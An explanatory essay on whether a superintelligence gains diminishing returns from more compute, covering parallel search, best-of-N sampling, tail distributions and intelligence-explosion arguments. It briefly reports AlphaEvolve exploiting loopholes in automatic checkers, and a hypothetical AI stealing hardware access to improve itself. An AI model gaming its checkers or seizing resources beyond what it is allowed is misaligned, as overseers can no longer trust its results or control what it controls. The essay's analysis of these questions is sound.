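# Does a superintelligence get diminishing returns from more compute? Parallel search and logarithmic returns to sampling

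## What would diminishing returns from compute mean for a superintelligence?

Compute is the amount of calculation an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses, which engineers measure in operations, in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or in money. Returns to compute are the gains in ability from using more of it, and they diminish when each extra unit adds less than the one before. Writers on the future of AI disagree about how steeply returns would diminish for a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of how quickly such a system could improve itself, and of how much a developer gains by owning more chips than its rivals, depend on the answer.

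A superintelligence given a thousand times more processors might become a thousand times more effective, somewhat more effective, or hardly more effective at all. Those who expect a large gain argue that much hard thinking is search, which can be divided well among many processors. Others reply that the best result improves only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the number of attempts. Both can be right about the same system, because "effective" has several meanings.

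### What extra processors buy

Serial compute is calculation in steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. Baking a loaf is serial because the dough has to rise before it goes into the oven, and adding bakers doesn't make it rise sooner. Parallel compute is calculation whose parts can run at the same time because none needs another's result. Stuffing ten thousand envelopes is parallel, so a hundred people can finish in about a hundredth of the time one person would take. Most jobs mix the two. A bakery with a hundred ovens can make far more bread in a day, but each loaf still takes as long to make.

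Developers use compute first to train a model and then to run it. The compute a trained model uses while working on a task is called test-time compute, or inference compute. One way to use it in parallel is to have the model attempt the same problem many times. Each independent attempt is a sample, and a checker selects which sample to keep. The checker can be a test, a vote among the samples, another model, or a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof). When someone who has forgotten the code to a bicycle lock tries different codes, each code is a sample, and the lock is a perfect checker because it opens only for the right one. A friend who picks the best of five openings a student has drafted for an essay is a much weaker checker.

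In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is especially good at tasks that break into parts, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, just as humans do things that no other animal can.

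More processors directly strengthen the collective form, because they run more copies. They increase speed only as far as engineers can split up the calculation inside a single train of thought. Faster chips would be a simpler way to increase speed, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noted that the old trend towards faster serial processing had broken down in 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. More processors do not directly improve quality, but they might do so indirectly if they are used to train a larger model, to generate many samples and keep the best, or to run a large population of AIs that work on designing a better mind. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others.

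Compute is better used to make one mind faster than to add more minds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also have to communicate, which a single fast mind avoids. Their one apparent advantage is a variety of knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

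Yudkowsky's example of a human collective is the "World Team" that played chess against Garry Kasparov over the internet in 1999. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played far above the level of its best individual members but lost after sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky blamed the limits of speech and argument, because no team member could analyse a position and then copy that state of mind into a hundred others, whereas AIs might be able to. He later added that the game is substantially weaker evidence because Kasparov had been reading the team's forum as they played.

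### Four kinds of return

A delivery firm that uses an AI to plan van routes could judge extra compute in four ways. The first is the time to solve a given problem, such as finding a route under 100 kilometres for one particular depot. This time can fall in proportion to the number of processors until only the serial steps remain. The second is the share of problems solved, such as the fraction of two hundred depots for which the system finds such a route overnight. This share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a system that already succeeds at 95 per cent of depots can gain at most five percentage points, even with a million times more compute.

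The firm could also measure the quality of the best answer by fixing the time at one hour and checking how short the best route is. Or it could measure the effect in the world by checking its accounts for fuel saved and contracts won.

These measures can give very different returns for the same search. Suppose the system tries routes at random, and routes become ten times rarer with each kilometre cut from their length. With a thousand times more processors, the system finds a route of any given length a thousand times sooner, but its best route after an hour is only three kilometres shorter. The return is linear when measured by time and logarithmic when measured by quality, and no further fact about the search would show that one of them is the real return. The financial value of those three kilometres depends on the business. They may save a little fuel, or they may win every contract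 from a rival whose routes are two kilometres longer.

The fourth measure is the hardest to define. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence necessarily brings a correspondingly large gain in power. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Yudkowsky's paper, called that reading too strong, or else trivial if "intelligence" merely names a kind of power. Anyone who defines intelligence by its effects makes it true by definition that large intelligence has large effects, but must still show that more compute produces intelligence in that sense.

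The world's unpredictability may also limit what any amount of computation can achieve. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty grows as a forecaster looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. The paper accepts this limit but finds no reason to think that humans are close to it. It cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the best entrants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other entrants predicted events 100 days ahead. Because the best entrants were human too, the result shows that people differ widely in forecasting ability, but not how much better than the best of them a forecaster could be.

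### How far apart the curves lie

Returns can diminish at very different rates. Every curve in the table starts at one unit of output for one unit of input. In the logarithmic column, output rises by one unit each time the input grows tenfold.

| Input multiplied by | Linear returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 4 |
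| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

Square-root returns diminish, but multiplying the input by a million still multiplies the output by a thousand. Doubling the output takes four times the input, however large the system already is. This is an example of a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With logarithmic returns, multiplying the input by a fixed factor only adds a fixed amount to the output. If each tenfold increase in input adds one unit of output, going from 4 units to 8 requires multiplying the input by ten thousand, and going from 8 to 16 requires multiplying it by another hundred million.

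The logarithmic column depends on a choice of step size, though. Logarithmic returns mean that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount, but that amount could be large or small. If it were the gap between a competent amateur and a world champion, then gaining three such steps from a thousand times more compute would be a very good return.

The choice of scale matters just as much. A tenfold increase in an amplifier's output power multiplies the figure in watts by ten but adds only ten to the figure in decibels. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) conceded that if the argument for runaway growth in intelligence succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepted only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent. This excludes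 implausible scales but gives no way to choose between two reasonable ones.

### Returns on reinvested thought

The debate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers argued that this depends most on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

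Chalmers saw several ways for the thesis to fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if that series never ended, the total improvement would be only about 21 per cent. The first gain is the same whether or not returns diminish, so an observer could not tell from an early success at self-improvement which case applied.

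Chalmers's thesis relates intelligence to design ability and does not mention processors. He did not count a mind as more intelligent if it only ran faster. Yudkowsky's paper brought in compute by asking about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gets back when it puts more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms into thinking, and uses that thinking to build larger, faster or better minds.

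Yudkowsky illustrated the possible answers with a nuclear pile, in which a number *k* gives the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Below 1, the reaction levels off. The first human-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. He chose the pile as a simple case in which a small change in the rate of return determines whether growth levels off or runs away, and did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

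For AI he described three scenarios. In the "intelligence explosion", with *k* well above 1, a system quickly improves itself by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware. In the "intelligence combustion", with *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single system gets far ahead of the others. He attributed this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. In the "intelligence fizzle", with *k* below 1, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy, and hardly anyone thinks they are worth building.

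The argument for a fizzle rests on a short calculation. An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gains log(*w*). It adds this gain to its next effort, which yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is a million and logarithms are base ten, the first round yields 6 and the second 6.0000026, so growth has almost stopped. A better algorithm might instead make all million units of work more productive, so that the gain multiplies the work, but the yields still level off, running 6, 6.78, 6.83. Growth continues if each round's gain adds to the gains of earlier rounds, as discoveries often do. The multiplier then climbs from 6 to 12.8 to 19.9 and keeps rising at a nearly steady pace, without exploding. Logarithmic returns therefore produce a fizzle only if gains don't accumulate.

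Yudkowsky found historical examples of several different curves for returns on thinking. Chess programs' ratings rose linearly as their computing power grew exponentially. Intel's research spending also grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew faster. He concluded that no single law covers all returns on thinking, and that forecasters should model the causes behind each curve instead of picking a favourite precedent.

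David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the intelligence explosion, puts more weight on the unfavourable cases. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is good evidence against linear returns. It is weaker evidence about whether returns follow a square root or a logarithm, because that depends on the scale each field uses to measure performance. In chess, for example, a given rating gap means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale.

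The value of a lead in compute depends on the same curves. A developer with ten times its rival's processors gets ten times the output under linear returns and about three times under square-root returns. Under logarithmic returns, it leads by the gain from one tenfold increase in compute, and that lead stays the same size however large both developers grow, provided the ratio holds. It could matter a great deal in a contest that the slightly better player nearly always wins.

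This assumes that both sides run equally good algorithms, and they may not. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with the later chess program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and was rated around 2,700. Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 with about a fifth of the compute.

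## Why might hard thinking be a search that many processors can share?

The case for large returns to parallel compute treats hard thinking as a kind of search. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Many hard tasks come down to proposing candidate answers and checking them.
2. A processor can try one candidate without waiting for the result of another.
3. Checking a candidate takes much less work than finding a good one.
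4. Therefore, more processors shorten the search in proportion to their number.

Many people can share the work of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. One person with a pencil can divide it by each prime number in turn until the twenty-third, 83, divides it evenly. Twenty-three people who each tried a different one of those primes would finish in the time of a single division. Anyone can then check the answer with one multiplication, 83 × 97, without repeating the search.

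Fast checking matters because every candidate must be checked. A drug company whose computers generate a thousand candidate molecules an hour gains little from generating two thousand if its chemists can test only five a day. Many problems in mathematics and computing have answers that are quick to check. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes such problems as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". Its examples include NP-complete problems, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case.

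The essay *Why AI may not foom*, posted on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to an AI improving itself. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway in intelligence.) The essay assumes that the AI could divide its search for upgrades perfectly among its processors, so that twice the hardware would find upgrades twice as fast. It still describes gradual growth as quite likely, partly because the easiest upgrades would come first.

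### One success in a million attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem takes one second and succeeds one time in a million, and the checker never makes a mistake. One processor needs a million attempts on average, which take about 11.6 days. A thousand processors make a thousand attempts every second and finish in about 17 minutes on average. Either way the search takes about a million attempts, so someone who rents processors by the second gets the answer eleven days sooner for almost the same price.

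The time can't fall below one second, because every attempt takes at least that long. Ten million processors would almost certainly succeed in the first second, and a billion would be no faster.

The same search looks different to someone with a deadline, who wants to know how likely it is to succeed in time. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. The chance that *N* independent attempts all fail is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one success is

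1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

While *N* is far below 1/*p*, this comes to almost exactly *N* × *p*. With *p* at one in a million, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

In the top rows, making ten times as many attempts raises the chance of success almost tenfold. The gain shrinks as *N* approaches a million. Ten million attempts would produce ten successes on average, but one is enough, so most of the extra attempts add nothing.

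Proportional returns can also be useless in practice. If one attempt in a trillion succeeds and each attempt takes a second, a thousand processors are still a thousand times faster than one, but they need about 32 years on average.

### Searches that a computer can score

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores the model's suggestions. They tried it on the open mathematical problem of how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid, three points wide in every dimension, in which no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions nobody can try every possibility, because there are around 3^1,600 of them, a number with more than 760 digits.

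The language model writes a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than proposing the points directly. A fixed program then adds points in order of priority, skips any that would complete a line, and counts the points it has added. FunSearch prompts the model to improve on two of the better functions so far. The experiments used on the order of a million samples and produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

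A million samples are a vanishingly small part of that space, so brute force can't explain the result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argued that most problems people care about have a structure that a short program can capture. One of their other solutions was a list of more than 200,000 vectors that a few lines of code could generate. Searching among short programs therefore made each attempt far more likely to succeed. Checking the programs also took computing power. The team typically ran ten evaluators for every copy of the language model, although the evaluators needed only inexpensive processors.

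Luck still played a large part, since only four of 140 separate runs reached 512 points. If a whole run counts as one attempt, *p* is about 2.9 per cent, and the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs and about 94 per cent in a hundred. Four successes are too few to estimate *p* precisely, but they show why a laboratory that can do a hundred runs at once has a real advantage over one that can do only ten.

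*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. It rewrites whole programs, uses stronger language models and gives them much more feedback. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Making each attempt a thousand times likelier to succeed is worth as much as having a thousand times more processors, provided the attempts use the same amount of compute. Each AlphaEvolve attempt uses more compute than a FunSearch attempt, so total compute falls by a smaller factor than the number of attempts.

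Counting samples also leaves out much of the searching. In most of the AlphaEvolve experiments in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each program the system wrote was itself a search method, with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates using little compute.

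Later systems have used modest numbers of programs. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compared methods over runs of about 800 programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern, which a computer can check exactly. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) called a language model once per step from a single script and, according to its title, set ten records for $28 on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings.

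Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes some early users. The payments company Klarna said it tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of a machine-learning system, and the retailer Coolblue said it cut its forecasting error by over 5 per cent in 200 iterations. These are customers' claims on a page that advertises the product, but they give an idea of the size of the searches. A search through a few thousand programs can keep a large data centre busy only if each program takes a lot of computing to check.

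Proof assistants such as Lean provide a stricter check for mathematical proofs, but Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof. FunSearch works best with a score that shows which of two failed attempts came closer, so its developers thought it poorly suited to proving theorems. Without such a score, a search cannot improve step by step towards an answer, and each attempt is more like an independent draw in the formula above.

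Translating a proof into Lean's language can also be difficult. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve propose a construction for another problem about points and lines, the finite field Kakeya problem. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then wrote a proof that the construction worked, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. This worked in three dimensions, where the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained the mathematics it used. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

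### Problems that grow exponentially

A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 codes, and each extra dial multiplies that number by ten. A thousand times more processors can crack the same lock a thousand times faster, but in the original time they can crack a lock with only three more dials. Critics of the argument from search say that the number of possibilities grows this way in many important problems, so even a huge increase in compute only lets an AI solve slightly larger ones.

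Two commenters on *Why AI may not foom* disagreed about how much parallel search helps. The first objected that exhaustive search divides well among processors, but the work grows so fast with problem size that it is practical only for toy problems. The second replied that doubling the hardware still solves a given problem twice as fast, but conceded that it doesn't solve a problem twice as big. Both were right, because the first was considering problem size and the second was considering time. The first commenter added that cleverer methods, which avoid searching everything, are generally harder to divide.

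The writer Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that more intelligent minds are harder to design. If the difficulty rises with the square of the mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also holds compute fixed, whereas a capable AI might acquire more.

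In an essay, Gwern sets out the general objection as a chain of claims and disputes each one. The objection is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that solving these brings slightly larger rewards, which have only small effects in the long run.

Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding an exact answer in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities, and the number of possible tours grows extremely fast as the list gets longer. Researchers have nevertheless found the shortest tour through as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of the world with 1,904,711 cities, they had come within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length by 2007, which is more than close enough for a delivery company.

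Small advantages can also decide a contest. Gwern compared chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The gap implies that Komodo would score 94 per cent against him. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A shipping firm may likewise gain a great deal by saving another 1 or 2 per cent on its routes, because the industry's profits are only a few per cent of revenue.

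Gwern's reply refutes the claim that complexity theory keeps every AI close to human ability, but it gives much less support to the claim that more processors bring large returns. Approximation and methods that work well in typical cases are algorithmic improvements, which help a system with ten processors as well as one with ten million. The world tour suggests diminishing returns. Once a route is within 0.05% of the best, more compute can only close that remaining gap, and Gwern accepts that closing it can take an enormous amount of compute.

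Gwern also grants that extra neurons have brought diminishing returns in animals. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, but he doubts that humans are so much smarter than other animals on an absolute scale. Humans still remade the planet. That is a good reason not to equate a small gain in ability with a small effect, but it doesn't make the gain any larger.

Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. If difficulty grows like the number of codes on a bicycle lock, each order of magnitude lets the search cover only one more dial. If it grows with the square of the problem's size, the size that can be solved grows with the square root of compute, and returns diminish far more slowly. Gwern doesn't establish which kind of growth is typical of the problems that matter. He concludes that showing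 what limits AI faces would require a much more detailed analysis, from computing resources through performance on many tasks to effects in the world. A forecast of very large returns would need the same analysis.

### What the argument needs

The argument from search depends on having a reliable way to check answers. AlphaEvolve's developers left out tasks that require manual experiments, because a program can't score them. The only sure way to check a political forecast is to wait for the event, and extra processors don't make it happen sooner. Even automatic checkers can have loopholes, which AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited instead of solving the problem.

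It also needs a chance of success above zero. If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. The critic of *Why AI may not foom* similarly argued that ten thousand chickens would not add up to a superhuman intelligence, even with their brains wired together.

Experiments with cheap language models show how much this condition matters. On one fairly simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed only about twice as many calls as a model that cost roughly 15 to 30 times as much per token, so buying many cheap attempts was clearly the better deal. On a harder problem, about collections of points called Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. No finite number of failures can show whether its chance of reaching them was zero or just tiny, but buying more attempts would be of little use in either case. More information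 sometimes helps when more attempts might not. In another experiment on Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known result until the mathematicians told it what size was possible, and then it matched that size.

The work must also divide into pieces, but some problems have steps that must be done in order. AlphaEvolve reached its 48-multiplication method through 15 mutations, or changes to its starting program. Checking one candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computing, according to Novikov and colleagues. Unless processors can split that check, the next generation of programs has to wait for it to finish.

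The search must also require little communication between processors. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, however, depend on sharing programs, because they build new ones on the best earlier ones.

This sharing may be less valuable than it looks. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 recorded runs of three methods on five tasks. Earlier comparisons had given each method the same number of proposals, which gave evolutionary search about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. Once the team matched the tokens and removed results that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolutionary search's lead over independent sampling was 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one task, it was 23 to 28 per cent. On most of these tasks, independent attempts did nearly as well,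 and they can all start at the same time.

Georgiev and colleagues directly measured the effect of more parallel work by running AlphaEvolve on one problem with between 2 and 20 threads, each making its own calls to the language model and sharing its best constructions with the others. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the best published result much sooner than with 2, but it needed more calls in total. Since 20 threads make calls about ten times as fast as 2, the higher total means that the speed-up was less than tenfold.

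## Why might the best of many samples improve only logarithmically?

Even when a search divides perfectly among processors, adding more of them may improve its best answer only slightly. In a July 2025 LessWrong essay, *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, Oliver Sourbut asked whether more thinking about a decision, without new data, must bring only logarithmic returns. He might produce a weak plan in one second, a reasonable one in five minutes and a better one in a day, but he guessed that a century of isolated thought would barely improve on a year.

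Sourbut's simplest model is best-of-*N*, which means drawing *N* samples and keeping the one the checker rates highest. He argued that no other method does better in the long run if all the extra compute is parallel.

Suppose a factory owner asks a language model for plans to cut the energy bill. The plans save £100,000 a year on average, and their savings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of £10,000, so about two-thirds save between £90,000 and £110,000. If the owner can always tell which plan is best, the best of ten saves about £115,000 on average, the best of a thousand about £132,000 and the best of a million about £149,000. Going from a thousand plans to a million takes a thousand times more compute and adds about £16,000.

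### A ceiling on the best of N

Sourbut proved that returns can be no better than logarithmic for a wide class of distributions. The proof uses the moment-generating function *M*(*t*), which is the average value of e^(*tX*), where *X* is the quality of one sample and *t* is any positive number. This average gives very good samples far more weight than ordinary ones, so *M*(*t*) is finite only if very good samples are rare enough.

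Write *B* for the best of *N* samples and E[*B*] for its average over many repetitions of the whole search.

1. The curve of e^*x* bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials of several numbers is at least the exponential of their average. For 0 and 2, the average of the exponentials is about 4.2, while e^1 is only 2.7. This rule, Jensen's inequality, means that e^(*t*E[*B*]) is at most the average of e^(*tB*).
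2. The value e^(*tB*) is the largest of *N* positive numbers, one for each sample. It cannot exceed their sum.
3. Each of those *N* numbers has an average of *M*(*t*), so their sum has an average of *N* × *M*(*t*).
4. Therefore e^(*t*E[*B*]) is at most *N* × *M*(*t*). Taking natural logarithms (written ln) and dividing by *t* gives the result:

E[*B*] ≤ (ln *N* + ln *M*(*t*)) / *t*

If *t* stays fixed while *N* grows, only ln *N* changes. Each tenfold increase in samples therefore raises the ceiling by the same amount, 2.3/*t*.

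Every positive *t* for which *M*(*t*) is finite gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest one is the most informative. For a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ln *M*(*t*) is *t*²/2, so the ceiling is (ln *N*)/*t* + *t*/2. A small *t* makes the first term large and a large *t* makes the second term large. The total is lowest when *t* is √(2 ln *N*), which makes the two terms equal, and the ceiling is then

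E[*B*] ≤ √(2 ln *N*)

The square root makes returns slightly worse than logarithmic. For 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 draws, the formula gives 2.1, 3.7 and 5.3 standard deviations, but these are upper limits. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on Gwern's website, calls the formula "hopelessly inaccurate" for small samples. A closer approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.5, 3.2 and 4.9, the figures used to calculate the factory owner's savings. Ten billion draws would raise the average best to only about 6.4.

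### Thin and heavy tails

How fast the best sample improves depends on the distribution's tail, the part that contains its rare, extreme values. About one in 44 of the factory plans saves at least £120,000, one in 740 at least £130,000, one in 32,000 at least £140,000, and one in 3.5 million at least £150,000. Each further £10,000 makes such plans rarer by a larger factor, first 17, then 43, then 110.

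An exponential tail is thicker, because answers become rarer by the same factor with each equal step in quality. The van routes that became ten times rarer with each kilometre saved had this kind of tail. If the average draw scores 1, the best of *N* draws scores about ln *N* + 0.58, so the best score grows with the logarithm of *N*.

Very high scores are much more common when the tail is heavy. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is 1/*x*^β, where a smaller β means a heavier tail. With β at 2, one draw in 100 scores above 10 and one in 10,000 scores above 100. With the exponential tail, only about one draw in 22,000 scores above 10, and a score above 100 would take more draws than any computer could make.

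| Draws | Normal tail | Exponential tail | Heavy tail (β = 2) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

The columns use different units, so only the growth within each column matters. Going from a thousand draws to a million multiplies the best value by 1.5 with the normal tail, by 1.9 with the exponential tail and by 32 with the heavy tail. The best of *N* draws from a Pareto distribution grows as *N*^(1/β), a power law. The proof sets no ceiling here, because *M*(*t*) is infinite for a Pareto distribution.

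Some distributions fall between these cases. If the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of a thousand draws is typically about 26 times as good as the median draw, and the best of a million about 130 times as good. Returns diminish faster than with the normal distribution if quality follows the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans. The best draw then improves only with the logarithm of the logarithm of *N*.

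The choice of scale can turn a thin tail into a heavy one. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so magnitudes have an exponential tail. But the energy released grows more than thirtyfold with each step, so energies have a heavy tail. Sourbut conceded that his real-world examples of logarithmic returns also depend on having a natural scale. These include Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number produced doubles.

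The factory owner can naturally measure a plan by the pounds it saves, and no plan can save more than the whole energy bill. Even a heavy tail must end there, after which more samples add nothing. A heavy tail is more plausible for something like a company's value or the number of people who use an invention, where the largest successes can be thousands of times bigger than typical ones. But Sourbut added the condition that the searcher must also be able to tell the extreme successes from the rest in advance, which is hard when an idea's value only becomes clear after years of use.

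### Trees and combinations

Logarithms also appear in searches that don't draw samples at random. A planner who can take any of ten actions each day has a million possible plans for six days, and each extra day multiplies the number by ten, like an extra dial on the bicycle lock. These possibilities form a tree that branches once a day. If each point in the tree has *b* branches, multiplying compute by *N* lets the planner look further ahead by

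log *N* / log *b* levels

With ten branches, a thousand times more compute adds three days.

Good rules of thumb cut off branches that aren't worth exploring. If they leave only two sensible actions a day, a million plans reach about 20 days ahead instead of six, and a thousand times more compute adds another ten days. The tree still grows exponentially, so depth still grows only logarithmically with compute. But without the rules, reaching 20 days would take 100 trillion times more compute than reaching six, so better judgement helps far more here than a larger computer.

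The quality of the plan also grows logarithmically only if each extra level adds about the same amount. Sourbut stated this as an assumption and asked when it might fail. If each extra day of foresight doubled the plan's value, then with ten branches per day, value would grow as a power law, roughly the 0.3 power of compute. Growth could also be slower than logarithmic, because looking one day further might add almost nothing when events that far ahead are too uncertain to plan for.

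Weather forecasting has this difficulty. If small errors in a forecast double every day, each extra day of useful forecast needs starting measurements that are twice as precise, and measurements a thousand times more precise add only about ten days. Sourbut thought that precision was similar to compute but not quite the same. Extra processors can run a weather model in finer detail, but they can't supply missing measurements.

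The number of ways to combine parts also grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a cook can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients, there are about a million possible recipes. With 30 ingredients, there are about a billion. A thousand times more compute therefore lets a search cover ten more ingredients. If the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients available, its quality rises with the logarithm of compute. The number of possibilities grows even faster if the order of ingredients matters.

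Sourbut also considered someone who divides time among several lines of inquiry and starts with the most promising. If the first is worth 1, the second a tenth, the third a hundredth and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.11. These returns are worse than logarithmic, but he admitted that assuming such a steep decline largely assumes the conclusion.

Owen Cotton-Barratt had earlier proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. It would hold, for example, if one problem cost £1,000 to solve, the next £10,000 and the next £100,000, and all were equally valuable. Each tenfold increase in the budget would then solve about one more problem. He claimed the law only over a reasonable range of spending, because it depends on how costs and values are distributed, and that distribution may change once researchers have solved the easier problems.

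### Research as draws from a distribution

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain technological progress. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the number of industrial researchers rose sharply, but the number of patents a year stayed roughly constant and productivity kept growing at about the same rate. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explained this by modelling research as random draws. Each draw is a new way to produce something, and the economy uses the best method anyone has found so far. As that method improves, fewer draws beat it, so it takes more and more research to produce the same number of patents.

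Productivity in the model keeps growing by a steady percentage only if the distribution has a heavy tail. Kortum (1994) inferred this from the data in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*. If patents arrive at a constant rate while productivity grows by a constant percentage, the average patent must improve on the previous best by a constant percentage, which requires a Pareto distribution. With a Pareto exponent β of 2, total draws that grow by 4 per cent a year raise productivity by about 2 per cent a year. With an exponential tail, the same draws would add a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

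In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) found another way to get steady growth by treating ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients, so that *N* ingredients make 2^*N* recipes. If the recipes' scores have an exponential tail with an average of 1, the best recipe scores about 14 with 20 ingredients, 28 with 40 and 56 with 80. The number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for the thin tail, so doubling the ingredients doubles the best score. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage, productivity does too.

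A forecast about compute depends heavily on how much compute it takes to evaluate all those recipes. Forty ingredients make about a trillion recipes, and 80 make about a trillion times as many. In Jones's model, researchers who evaluate a new ingredient learn the quality of every recipe it makes possible. A computer that had to test each recipe separately would need about a trillion times as much compute to double its best score, so it would still face logarithmic returns.

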